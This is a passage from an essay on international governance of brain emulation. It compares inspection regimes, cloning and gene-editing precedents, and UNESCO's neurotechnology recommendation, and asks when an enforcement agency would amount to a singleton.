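Nuclear inspectors also adjust their schedule to how fast a cheater could act. They aim to notice within a month if a bomb's worth of separated plutonium goes missing, and within a year for material that would take longer to turn into a weapon. They would need to notice a stolen saved state within hours, and the thief could copy it, which is impossible with plutonium.

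States may not use the inspection powers a treaty gives them. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, with no right of refusal, but Scher notes that no member has ever done so. A member that accused another would look foolish if it were wrong, and might reveal its spies even if it were right. A treaty on emulation could avoid this problem by requiring inspections of some randomly chosen sites, which wouldn't imply an accusation.

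Attempts to control biology have mostly produced weaker rules. In 2001, France and Germany proposed that the United Nations negotiate a treaty against cloning babies. Almost every government was against such cloning, but the United States and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for research. Governments couldn't agree on this, so in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against all human cloning, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Britain and other opponents continued to allow the research. Nobody is known to have cloned a baby since, but this is weak evidence that the declaration worked, because cloning humans is difficult and few people want it. Cheap emulated workers would be much more tempting. The failed negotiations suggest that if states agree only on banning torture of emulations, for instance, they should ban that first and argue about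 copying for profit later.

By 2018, scientists widely agreed that nobody should yet create babies from edited embryos. That November, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none had raised a public alarm. Breaking the norm did have consequences: colleagues condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China made the practice a specific crime. No one has confirmed another such birth outside his project, although American start-ups were raising money for embryo editing by 2025.

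A professional norm might restrain emulation research in the same way while the research depends on a few hundred specialists who want one another's respect. It would have little effect on a secret state project, whose scientists would have their government's approval. A single breach of a norm against copying could also have much larger consequences than He Jiankui's experiment, which affected three children, because it could start a population of emulations that doubled every few weeks.

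The agreement closest to whole-brain emulation is UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025. Governments that follow it would protect mental privacy, freedom of thought and the data that devices collect from people's nervous systems. It could help establish that nobody may scan a brain or use the data without consent. But it deals mainly with devices for living people and has no inspectors or penalties. The United States, home to many of the companies involved, is also due to leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

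### When a treaty becomes a singleton

A treaty would need an agency to enforce its limits on everyone, and that agency would have to be able to search any building and defeat any state or alliance that resisted. The treaty couldn't let members leave, because a state that meant to cheat would leave first. Such an agency would meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton. No rival could threaten it, and if most workers were emulations, its limit on copies would determine the size of the world's population and largely determine wages. The treaty might forbid the agency to interfere with taxes or borders, but nobody could enforce that ban.

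Bostrom also concludes in *Superintelligence* that an agency able to enforce treaties about rival states' vital interests would in effect be a singleton. Shulman expects his joint teams to produce a singleton if enough states take part, because the teams would eventually watch and test every citizen in the world. The weaker arrangements differ from a singleton in how much they can monitor and whom they can punish.

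| Arrangement | Who checks | What a violator faces | Could the strongest state defy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional norm | Colleagues, journals and funders | Disgrace, perhaps prosecution at home | Yes |
| Trade club | Members' own agencies | Loss of trade and chips | Yes, if it can supply itself |
| Treaty with inspectors | An international body | Sanctions, and rivals who drop their own limits | Yes, by leaving |
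| Joint teams everywhere, no right to leave | Copies from every member | Force by all the others | Only if it can defeat them together |
| Agency stronger than any alliance | The agency | Force by the agency | No |

There is no sharp line between the rows. Even a norm could develop into a singleton, like the moral code in Bostrom's example.

States can choose how far down the table to go, and needn't decide at once. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn want drastic measures, possibly including a singleton, to be available in case a failure to cooperate would otherwise end in catastrophe. Keeping such an option ready is dangerous, because rivals will see the preparations as a bid for power. States could reduce this fear by giving each major member a veto over the use of force and by letting the treaty expire unless they renewed it. Members could then leave a treaty that had become oppressive, but a state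 that planned to cheat could also leave, as North Korea did.
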